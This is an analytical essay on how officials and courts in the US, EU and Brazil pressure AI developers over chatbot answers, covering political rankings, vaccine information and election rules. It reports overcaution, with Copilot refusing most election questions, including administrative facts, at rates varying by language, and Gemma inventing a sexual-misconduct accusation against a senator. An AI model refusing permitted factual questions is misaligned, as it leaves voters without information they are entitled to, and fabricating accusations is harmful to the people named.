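Anyone can check the facts Bailey listed, but other facts were relevant too. According to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots cited Trump's use of "shylock", an antisemitic term for a moneylender, and his 2022 dinner with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. These facts can all be true, and a ranking depends on how much weight each one gets.

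Suppose someone scores presidents from 1 to 5 on policy and on personal conduct, giving Trump 5 for policy and 1 for conduct, and another president 3 for both. With these invented scores, Trump ranks higher if policy counts for more than half of the total and lower if it counts for less. No historical record or law specifies the correct weight. Someone also has to decide whether support for Israel is a good measure of opposition to antisemitism, which people dispute.

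Bailey could fairly have asked for a correction if a chatbot had given the wrong year for the embassy's move. But when he treated the move as proof that the ranking was false, he was asking the companies to adopt his view of how much it should count. The disagreement was about how to weigh what he called "objective historical facts", which were never in dispute.

A complaint about a ranking can still include factual objections. If a chatbot had left out the Abraham Accords or invented a quotation, Bailey could have sent the missing or correct information and left the ranking to the company. The company could have its chatbot set out the evidence and explain that the order depends on how the user weighs it. This would probably be more useful than a bare list, though choosing to answer this way would still be an editorial decision.

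Accuracy is also harder to judge from one answer than Bailey assumed. Roose explains in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that two people can get very different replies to the same question, depending on their chat history and the version of the model. A chatbot might rank Trump last one day and third the next. A fair investigation would have repeated the question many times and asked similar questions about politicians of both parties.

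### A false accusation against a senator

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a much stronger factual complaint. Someone had asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build on, whether Blackburn had been accused of rape. Gemma falsely answered that a state trooper had accused her of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. In a letter to Google's chief executive on October 30, 2025, Blackburn (2025) wrote that no one had ever made such an accusation and that she had run in 1998, not 1987. The links Gemma gave to news articles led to error pages or unrelated stories.

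The day before, Blackburn had raised another case at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on jawboning. Gemma had generated false statements that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that language models are known to produce such fabrications and that the company was working to reduce them.

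Blackburn gave Google a week to explain how the accusation had arisen, which safeguards had failed, and how it would remove the false material and prevent more. She also asked what Google had done to eliminate political bias from Gemma. She ended with a broader demand: "Shut it down until you can control it."

Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through an API. Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Google attributed the removal to misuse of a model meant for developers. Starbuck had also sued over the false claims about him, so Blackburn's letter wasn't the only source of pressure.

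Blackburn wasn't satisfied with the withdrawal. In a second letter, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she objected that it didn't affect the hundreds of products into which developers had already built Gemma. This was a sound point, because a company can't recall or correct a model that others have copied. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, didn't repeat the accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma's error. One good answer from a different product doesn't prove that, but it makes it harder for Google to call the error unavoidable.

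The falsehood was damaging, and nobody had to weigh competing values to recognise it. Like any private citizen, Blackburn was entitled to ask Google to fix it. Her letter was public and mentioned no bill, fine or investigation. A single senator can't penalise a company, although the Commerce Committee can summon its executives and draft laws that affect it. A court would probably treat the letter as lawful persuasion.

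However, the false answer doesn't justify all of Blackburn's claims and demands. She called it part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", but two false stories about conservatives can't establish such a pattern. Testing for one would require asking Gemma the same question about many politicians from both parties. If it invented crimes for 20 of 100 Republicans and 19 of 100 Democrats, it would be dangerous but show no clear political bias. In the second letter, she demanded that Google shut down its AI models "completely", which would also have removed many accurate and lawful answers.

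Blackburn could therefore cite accuracy to justify asking Google to correct the false statement, and perhaps to explain it. She couldn't have cited it to justify threatening Google with legislation until Gemma's answers about conservatives became more favorable. She could also sue for defamation, as Starbuck did. As a public official, she would have to prove that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, which is difficult when nobody at the company has read what the model wrote. If Gemma repeated the claim after her letter, it would be harder for Google to say it didn't know.

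### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed his order on July 23, 2025, two weeks after Bailey wrote his letters. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

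The order's best example is a factual error, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings in the pictures it made. Roose traces the complaint about the Founding Fathers to Google's Gemini in early 2024. A user who asks for a picture of George Washington has good reason to complain if the model changes Washington's race. But the order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Scholars disagree about how far these explain differences between groups, and a chatbot that ignored their work would give a less complete account of the subject.

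The neutrality rule is milder than the order's title suggests. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump also told the budget office to let companies comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore keep some political judgments in its model if it was open about them.

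Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required agencies to obtain each model's acceptable-use policy, a summary of its training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies could also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests. They had until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing rules. Vought restated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI.

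Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract terms, and these varied a good deal:

| Text | What it requires | If the supplier falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Agencies buy only truthful and neutral models | After a chance to fix the problem, the supplier pays the cost of removing the model |
| Energy Department clause, spring 2026 | Default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | Free repairs, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
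| General Services Administration (GSA) draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | The supplier may owe removal costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The supplier must ensure that the model follows both principles | Removal costs up to a set limit |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Suspension at any time; removal costs of up to 25% of the order's value |

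The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires suppliers to test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester might ask for a poem praising a Republican president, then one praising a Democratic president, and check whether the model treats both requests alike. This is a sensible test for bias because officials don't have to decide what the right political answer is. It works less well for factual questions. If only one of two politicians has a criminal conviction, a model that describes their criminal records the same way is wrong about one of them.

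The Energy Department's two goals can also conflict. The truthful answer to whether fraud decided the 2020 election is that it didn't. That answer disadvantages the viewpoint of people who believe it did, and the clause bars default answers from disadvantaging "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A reasonable official would put accuracy first, but a partisan one could cite the neutrality rule and demand that the supplier change the answer at its own expense. The department has exempted, at least for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, and the clause doesn't cover national security systems.

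The GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, came closer to imposing a strict rule. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the agency's June draft eased many terms of the March version but tightened the one on bias. Under the June draft, the government could test a model without warning and keep its testing methods secret until it used the results against the supplier. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported one trade group's objection that contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality. Many contractors sell access to models that other companies built.

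The GSA then dropped most of the disputed language. The final clause, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mainly calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comments, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

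Trump's order remains in force, so agencies may buy only models that follow both principles. Vought's guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What the government may ask of a supplier

The government doesn't have to buy a chatbot it considers unreliable. A tax agency, for example, can reasonably refuse one that lectures taxpayers about politics. Trump made this argument in the order, writing that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The Supreme Court gave the government similar freedom in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it upheld a ban on abortion counselling in family planning projects that received federal money.

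But the government may not use its money to control what people say outside the work it pays for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule went beyond how they spent the money and required them to profess a belief. In 1996 the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. A rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's officials brought that case.

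Language models fit awkwardly into this distinction because a developer usually sells much the same model to everyone. If an agency asks for special instructions in its own copy, the public version doesn't change, and the request is probably lawful. Vought's guidance allows for this by listing customisable instructions among the controls a supplier can offer. But under the order, agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and the GSA clause covers how a supplier designs and trains a model as well as how it configures one. Training a separate model for the government would be expensive, so a developer might instead change the model everyone uses. The purchasing rule would then alter the answers the public gets.

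Lakier told Roose that the order looked like "an unconstitutional act of jawboning", because the government seemed to be withholding money from companies whose outputs it disliked. Trump's remarks at the signing support her reading. He said, "Once and for all, we are getting rid of woke," and spoke of what the American people want from AI, a broader aim than getting good software for federal offices. The final text of the GSA clause is easier to defend than his speech, since a buyer is clearly allowed to ask for accuracy.

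The order could still pressure companies even if a court would strike it down. Shortly before Trump signed it, the Defense Department had awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Lakier thought perhaps nobody would challenge the order, and was surprised that such powerful companies had given in so easily. Anthropic sued the government in 2026, but Calvert describes that suit as being about military uses of its models rather than their factual answers.

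The clause's effect now depends largely on how officials use the vague words that remain in it. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the EFF worried that an agency could label certain content "ideological" and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw some room for an official to coerce a supplier, but much less than in the earlier drafts. If agencies published their test questions and results, outsiders could see whether the tests checked for errors or for disagreement with the president.

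### The charge against the Biden administration

Republicans had accused the Biden administration of the same kind of interference. In a December 2024 staff report, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority charged that the administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech. The administration had tried to influence AI developers. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. That October, Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

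"Harmful bias" is as open to interpretation as "woke". A developer that trained its model to be more careful about race at the White House's request might have produced the kind of answers that Trump later complained about. Calling the request "voluntary" doesn't show that companies were free to refuse, since Bailey also asked for voluntary compliance. In 2023 the White House was preparing rules for the industry, and some companies may have felt they had to agree.

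Still, these public acts are far from coercion under *Vullo*. The companies' public commitments didn't specify how a chatbot should answer any political question or set a penalty for refusing. Bailey, by contrast, singled out one answer about one president and named the law that the companies might have broken. Companies were required to report safety tests, but that requirement didn't oblige them to change any answers.

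Private messages could change this assessment, for instance if they showed that a White House official had tied a contract or regulation to a particular kind of answer. Platformer reports that in March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the administration had pressured them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. The committee was still looking for such evidence three months after publishing the charge.

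A subpoena is a reasonable way to look for secret pressure on companies, but it can also put pressure on them. Platformer argues that Jordan has for years used companies' internal messages to shame them into changing their policies, as Douek expected Bailey to do. The committee could reduce that risk by requesting only the correspondence between officials and the companies, not employees' internal discussions of how a chatbot should talk about politics.

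## When the official source is itself disputed: health agencies and vaccines

A developer that would rather not judge disputes itself could have its chatbot repeat the position of the responsible public agency. For vaccine safety in the United States, that agency is the CDC. On November 19, 2025, the CDC abandoned its long-standing position on whether vaccines cause autism.

### The rewritten page

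The CDC used to tell readers that studies showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", as quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The new version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the ground that studies "have not ruled out" a link between autism and the vaccines given to infants. It also says the CDC's old statement violated the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish.

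Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change (Swenson, 2025). CDC officials said that political appointees in Kennedy's department made the change without consulting the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. Kennedy accepted that large studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and of mercury-based preservatives had found no link, according to Straight Arrow News' *RFK Jr. says he ordered CDC website change regarding vaccines and autism*.

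The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk and explained in a footnote that the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, had backed Kennedy's nomination after Kennedy promised to leave such statements up.

Medical groups rejected the new text within a day. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, none of which supported a link. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) called the idea outdated and disproven. A week later, AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the CDC's claim false. Kennedy's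 former group, Children's Health Defense, praised the change, according to HealthDay (2025).

In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote but left the rest of the page unchanged. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the new note no longer mentions Cassidy and says scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" from an administration that wanted his support for its nominee to run the CDC. He agreed to support her but still said the page was wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected that researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are primarily genetic.

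By August, Kennedy's own research had found no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported that month, in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, that President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination anyway. A chatbot that deferred to the CDC's page would have repeated text that a cabinet secretary had ordered and a senator had bargained over.

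### Three rules for answering a parent

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism. The developer could have told it to follow the responsible agency, to follow the balance of published evidence, or to report any disagreement with dates. The answers would have been roughly these:

| Rule | November 18, 2025 | November 20, 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the agency | No, studies show no link | Studies haven't ruled it out | Studies haven't ruled it out |
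| Follow the evidence | No good evidence that they do | No good evidence that they do | No good evidence that they do |
| Report the disagreement | No, and the CDC and medical bodies agree | The CDC changed its position on November 19; medical bodies reject the change | The same, plus the July footnote and the lack of new evidence |

The first rule is simple, anyone can check whether the chatbot followed it, and a company with no epidemiologists doesn't have to claim expertise it lacks. But in this case, a chatbot told to follow the government could have found official support for either answer. The heading on the CDC's page contradicts the text below it, and HealthDay found that other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still reported no link.

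This case also reverses the usual advice about stale information. A model relying on training data from before the change would probably have given a better answer than one that searched the web, which might have found the new page. A data feed from the CDC, like the one Democracy Works supplies for voting, would have sent the new wording to every connected chatbot at once. A polite email from the CDC asking OpenAI to make the same change would probably have been lawful, but OpenAI would have had good reason to refuse.

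Following the evidence takes more work because the CDC's argument has some substance. The agency cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old statement covered all vaccines, but researchers haven't tested each one separately.

Researchers have tested the main explanations for how vaccines could cause autism. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) reviews studies of the MMR vaccine, mercury-based preservatives, aluminium and the number of substances in vaccines, none of which found a link. No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers can only show, with more and more data, that any effect would have to be very small. If "not ruled out" were enough to justify a warning, almost everything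 a baby encounters would need one.

The CDC's use of a Danish study shows why a chatbot can't simply count citations. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The CDC instead picked out a supplementary result, a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The journal's editor had already pointed out that the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of those would still look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and about half of the 27 would point towards harm.

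A careful answer would therefore give the parent a little more detail than the CDC's old one. It would explain that the evidence against a link is very strong for MMR, and that large studies of aluminium have found no link either. It would add that some infant vaccines have not been studied separately, but that no good evidence implicates them.

The third rule, reporting the disagreement, is more open than the other two, but it can make the evidence look evenly balanced when it is lopsided. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* describes a poll in which 63 percent of US adults had heard the claim that scientists had proved MMR vaccines cause autism. Fewer than 5 percent thought it was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorsed false claims were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines, though the poll can't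 show which came first. Someone already unsure could take "the CDC and doctors disagree" as a reason to wait. The third rule works best when the answer gives the evidence first and then explains that the CDC changed its page, when, and on whose orders.

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares chatbots' answers before and after the change. The closest is an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues ran in February 2025, nine months before the change. HealthDay (2026) reports that they questioned five chatbots about vaccines and four other subjects that attract misinformation, and that experts rated 49.6 percent of the answers problematic. Someone could repeat the vaccine questions with web search on and off and record which CDC page, if any, each chatbot cited.

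### Facebook and the man-made virus

Facebook has tried something close to the first rule. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, it began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the ban on May 26, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. President Biden announced the same day that he had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to look into the question, including the possibility of a laboratory accident.

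The ban had lasted about fifteen weeks. The genetic evidence, which had persuaded many virologists that nobody engineered the virus, hardly changed in that time, but respectable opinion did. In mid-May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations. A natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory, so the claim Facebook banned wasn't quite the one the scientists wanted investigated. But a moderator or a user could easily confuse the two.

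The policy's most direct harm was the loss of lawful posts about a question that investigators hadn't settled. Nobody has published a count of those posts. The reversal also gave people a reason to distrust later removals, including removals of false claims. Scientific advice wasn't the only influence on the decision. In internal emails that the House Judiciary Committee released in 2023, a Facebook executive attributed the removals partly to pressure from the Biden administration and thought the company shouldn't have made them.

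Facebook's defenders answer that it had to moderate enormous numbers of posts in an emergency, had no virologists and changed course when the experts did. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, accepted part of this argument in April 2023. It supported removing harmful health falsehoods while the global emergency lasted, but told Meta to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims it was removing and to consult more widely.

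The defence works well for a claim that bleach cures COVID-19, since someone who believes it may die within hours. It is much weaker for claims about the virus's origin, because a wrong belief about where the virus came from doesn't physically harm the person who holds it. Some defenders would reply that the banned claim encouraged hostility towards Asian people, which was a real danger, but Facebook could have removed the abuse without removing the hypothesis. A chatbot developer has even less excuse for a ban, because its chatbot can answer that the origin is unknown and explain why.

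### Do you need a passport to register?

Official sources can also conflict on election rules. On March 25, 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Election Assistance Commission to require documentary proof of citizenship, such as a passport, from people who register to vote with the federal form. The White House announced that the commission would do so. State election offices kept accepting the existing form, on which applicants swear under penalty of perjury that they are citizens. That April, a chatbot could have told a voter that the proof was required, based on the White House's announcement, or that it wasn't, based on a state website.

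The state websites were right about the rule in force. The president had announced that the commission would change the federal form, but Congress had given the commission the job of writing it, in consultation with state election chiefs, and the commission hadn't changed it. On April 24 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., blocked the requirement, and on October 31 she made her ruling permanent. She held that the Constitution leaves such rules to the states and Congress.

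So the commission is the authority on what the federal form asks for, and the state election office is normally the authority on how to register under that state's law. The state office still matters in Arizona, for example, because the state requires documentary proof of citizenship to vote in state elections. People who register there with the federal form and supply no proof can vote only in federal elections. "You don't need a passport" is true in Arizona, since other documents will do, but it omits the need for some proof to vote in state elections.

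When somebody challenges a rule in court, a judge's order outranks both offices while it is in force, but only for the people and provisions it covers. A chatbot has to report such orders narrowly. In August 2026, for example, the Supreme Court let a later order on mail voting go ahead, and a chatbot would have been wrong to say that the Court had upheld it.

### What an agency can settle

Deferring to an agency is most justified on administrative facts, such as which vaccines are on the CDC's schedule, because the agency's own decision makes them true. Whether one of those vaccines causes autism doesn't depend on what the CDC decides, so on that question the agency is offering expert evidence that others can check.

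Even the childhood vaccine schedule became difficult to report in 2026. In January the CDC announced a new one without the usual vote of its vaccine advisory committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. The AAP and others challenged it in February, and on March 16 a federal court put it on hold in a preliminary ruling. A coalition of states brought a separate case, which Georgetown Law tracks, arguing that federal health agencies had downgraded vaccines without following the required procedures. A chatbot that still presented the January schedule as current in late March would have been wrong, even though it repeated the CDC's decision accurately.

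The AAP publishes its own schedule, which a dozen major medical organisations endorse, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *States sue over CDC’s overhauled vaccine schedule, fueling online debate*. If a parent asks what the CDC recommends, the chatbot should give the CDC's schedule and mention any court order that affects it. If the parent asks which vaccines a baby should have, that is a request for medical advice, and the chatbot should at least mention that the AAP's schedule differs. If the parent asks what a school requires, the answer is in state law.

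Official pages can also disappear. Hoffman (2026) reports that the CDC removed thousands of pages, apparently to comply with one of Trump's executive orders, and that courts made it restore some of them. Public Citizen, which represented the doctors' group and the city that sued, says that hundreds of pages were restored and that 11 agencies had acted unlawfully. While the pages were down, a chatbot limited to live government sites would have been less useful to a doctor than one that could also use dated archived copies.

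Sometimes an office also gets its own facts wrong. In 2012 Maricopa County, Arizona, printed the correct election date, November 6, on English materials but November 8 on some of the Spanish ones. A chatbot that repeated the date in the Spanish version would have told voters to vote two days late. Checking that date against the English version or the date set by federal law would have exposed the mistake.

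## Election rules for chatbots in the European Union, Brazil and India

American officials have mostly dealt with AI developers through letters, meetings and purchasing terms. The European Union and Brazil have instead put election duties for AI services into binding rules. India has also taken regulatory steps on AI in elections, according to *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio. Unlike a phone call, binding rules can give a company clear notice and a way to appeal, but they can also restrict much more speech.

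### How EU law reaches a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a service, its provider must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The duty concerns how a company manages risk, so the Commission doesn't have to rule on any particular answer. If ChatGPT kept giving Greek voters the wrong election date, for example, the Commission could ask OpenAI how it finds and corrects such errors.

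In spring 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, the Commission issued guidelines on election risks. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guidelines treat both creating and spreading AI-generated content as sources of systemic risk. A large service therefore has to consider what its own chatbot writes as well as the fake pictures its users share.

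On March 14, 2024, the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI and elections to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. On May 17 it asked Bing for internal documents and data about Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and image generator, which Bing had left out of its first reply. Both times the Commission sought evidence about risks and didn't ask for a different answer to a political question. The companies' replies aren't public, and Stanusch and colleagues knew of no formal investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests changed anything.

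At that time the law covered chatbots only as part of other services. Copilot was part of Bing, which the Commission had designated in April 2023. Gemini's position was less clear because it had its own web address. ChatGPT was not part of any designated service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes the Commission's view that large AI models could be covered if they were "integrated into another service already designated". By that reasoning the law also covers Grok's answers on X and the AI summaries in Google Search, but not Claude's app.

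On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated and had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI had reported 120 million the previous October, and the Commission had hoped to finish the procedure by the end of March. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Companies that break the rules can be fined, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

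It isn't obvious how the DSA applies to chatbots, because it defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the following months to settle many of the open questions. The EU's separate AI Act adds little for now, because it presumes that a model built into a designated service meets the Act's risk duties unless a significant risk emerges that the DSA doesn't cover.

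### Copilot's refusals in ten languages

Stanusch and colleagues, several of whom work at the research group AI Forensics, tested how three chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European and US elections. They measured how often a safeguard blocked the answer, but didn't systematically grade the answers that weren't blocked.

Gemini answered only 2 percent of the election prompts, while ChatGPT refused almost none. One of its answers wrongly stated that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

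Copilot's refusal rate depended on the language. The researchers sent it 2,000 automated queries, with 50 prompts about each of the European and US elections in ten languages, each asked twice. Copilot refused 93 percent of the prompts about the European election in English but only 23 percent in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96 percent in English to 20 percent in German. In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed only the election keywords in the prompts. In Dutch, Copilot refused 74 percent of the prompts with US keywords and 39 percent of those with European ones.

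These figures don't prove that Greek speakers got worse information, since an English speaker who only wanted the date of the vote may have been refused an answer. But the gaps are hard to defend as policy, because a question that is too risky to answer in English doesn't become safe when it is translated into Greek.

Stanusch and colleagues would rather chatbots refuse strictly than follow ChatGPT's approach, unless the company has another effective safeguard. That preference is reasonable for requests to write propaganda, which they also tested, but less convincing for administrative facts. A company can supply the correct date from a checked source, as OpenAI later did in the United States.

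Television coverage seems to have done more than the Commission to bring about Copilot's safeguard. On May 3, 2024, the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur, working with the researchers, reported that Copilot would help to create propaganda. Microsoft promised safeguards, and the code that blocked election answers appeared that month. The Commission's March request may have contributed, but its more pointed request to Bing came two weeks after the broadcast. Publicity probably also helped to get Grok's false ballot deadlines corrected.

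The safeguard had weakened three months after the first tests, when the researchers repeated 50 of the European prompts. Refusals had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. The European vote was over by then, which may explain the change. But the researchers discovered it by chance, and voters would have had no way of knowing about it.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

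Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the country's election rules and also judges disputes under them. Its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), issued before that year's municipal elections, required campaigns to label images and sound made with AI and banned the use of AI to create and spread false content.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) extended its rules to chatbots' answers in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which its judges approved unanimously on March 2. An AI provider may not rank, recommend or suggest candidates or parties, even when a user asks, nor may it give an opinion or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the text, argued that this would keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions. A separate rule bans new AI-made material that uses a candidate's image or voice from 72 hours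 before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if it is labelled.

The article on chatbots deals with advice and doesn't mention factual errors such as wrong dates or polling places. It might still prohibit some accurate answers. For example, if a user asks whether a candidate has a criminal conviction, a truthful "yes" disfavours that candidate. The court would presumably not punish such an answer, but the article contains no exception for accurate information.

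The procedure is clearest for posts. Platforms must remove unlawful AI-made campaign material immediately, on their own initiative or when a court orders it. In 2022, Brasil de Fato reported that platforms had two hours to obey the court's orders to remove content that threatened the election, with the limit cut to one hour from two days before the vote until three days after. The court's president could also extend a ruling to identical copies without a new request. Under the 2026 rules, platforms that know of a ruling must remove copies without waiting for another order.

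Platforms must also remove some posts before any judge has seen them, including false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting machines. They must tell the user why and offer an appeal. The user can then ask a court to restore the post but must show that it was lawful. Under an August decision by the TSE (2026), courts can act against AI-made or manipulated content when there are signs that it could mislead voters and breaks the transparency rules.

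A chatbot's answer is harder to police because there's no post to delete. The provider has to change how the model answers everyone who asks a similar question, and the resolution sets no timetable for that. The court instead required compliance plans with measurable indicators from companies with more than five million users in Brazil (Sacchitiello, 2026, *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*). The July order that set out the details let companies keep data about their AI confidential (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral*). Eleven platforms filed documents, and Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, found that these included ways to avoid recommending a vote.

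### Did the chatbots comply?

In April, six months before the election, chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

ITS Rio tested seven chatbots in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May. It asked, for example, which presidential candidate would be best for health or the economy. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to 78 percent:

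| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The increase comes entirely from Meta AI. Without it, the average falls slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. Meta AI had refused election questions in March, and Meta replaced its model in April, which ITS Rio thinks may explain the reversal. Each percentage also seems to be based on only about a dozen answers, so one answer can move a chatbot's score by eight or nine points. The ban had no clear effect in its first two months, but the test doesn't show that it backfired.

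ITS Rio also read the ban strictly, because no court had yet interpreted it, and counted any ranking of candidates as a violation, whatever the criterion. In one of the May answers, Claude declined to name the best candidate and then summarised the polls, starting with the leader. Any list of candidates has to put one of them first, and many people would consider this answer neutral.

A study by the Brazilian institution FGV, published just before the first round, found the same problem. Chatbots generally avoided recommending anyone, but when they named both leading candidates, they put President Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro 98.7 percent of the time. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, cautions that this isn't a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, so the chatbots were probably following the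 polls or starting with the sitting president. A rule against "prioritising" candidates would be easier to follow if the court had said which order is acceptable, and random order would be the simplest choice.

Factual errors were less common than rankings. The campaign group Eko put 25 questions to four chatbots in June and July, posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that 24 percent of Meta AI's answers were wrong or partly wrong, compared with 12 percent for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 percent for Gemini. Some errors concerned election deadlines. ITS Rio found factual errors in only 4 percent of answers in May, but it asked mostly about candidates.

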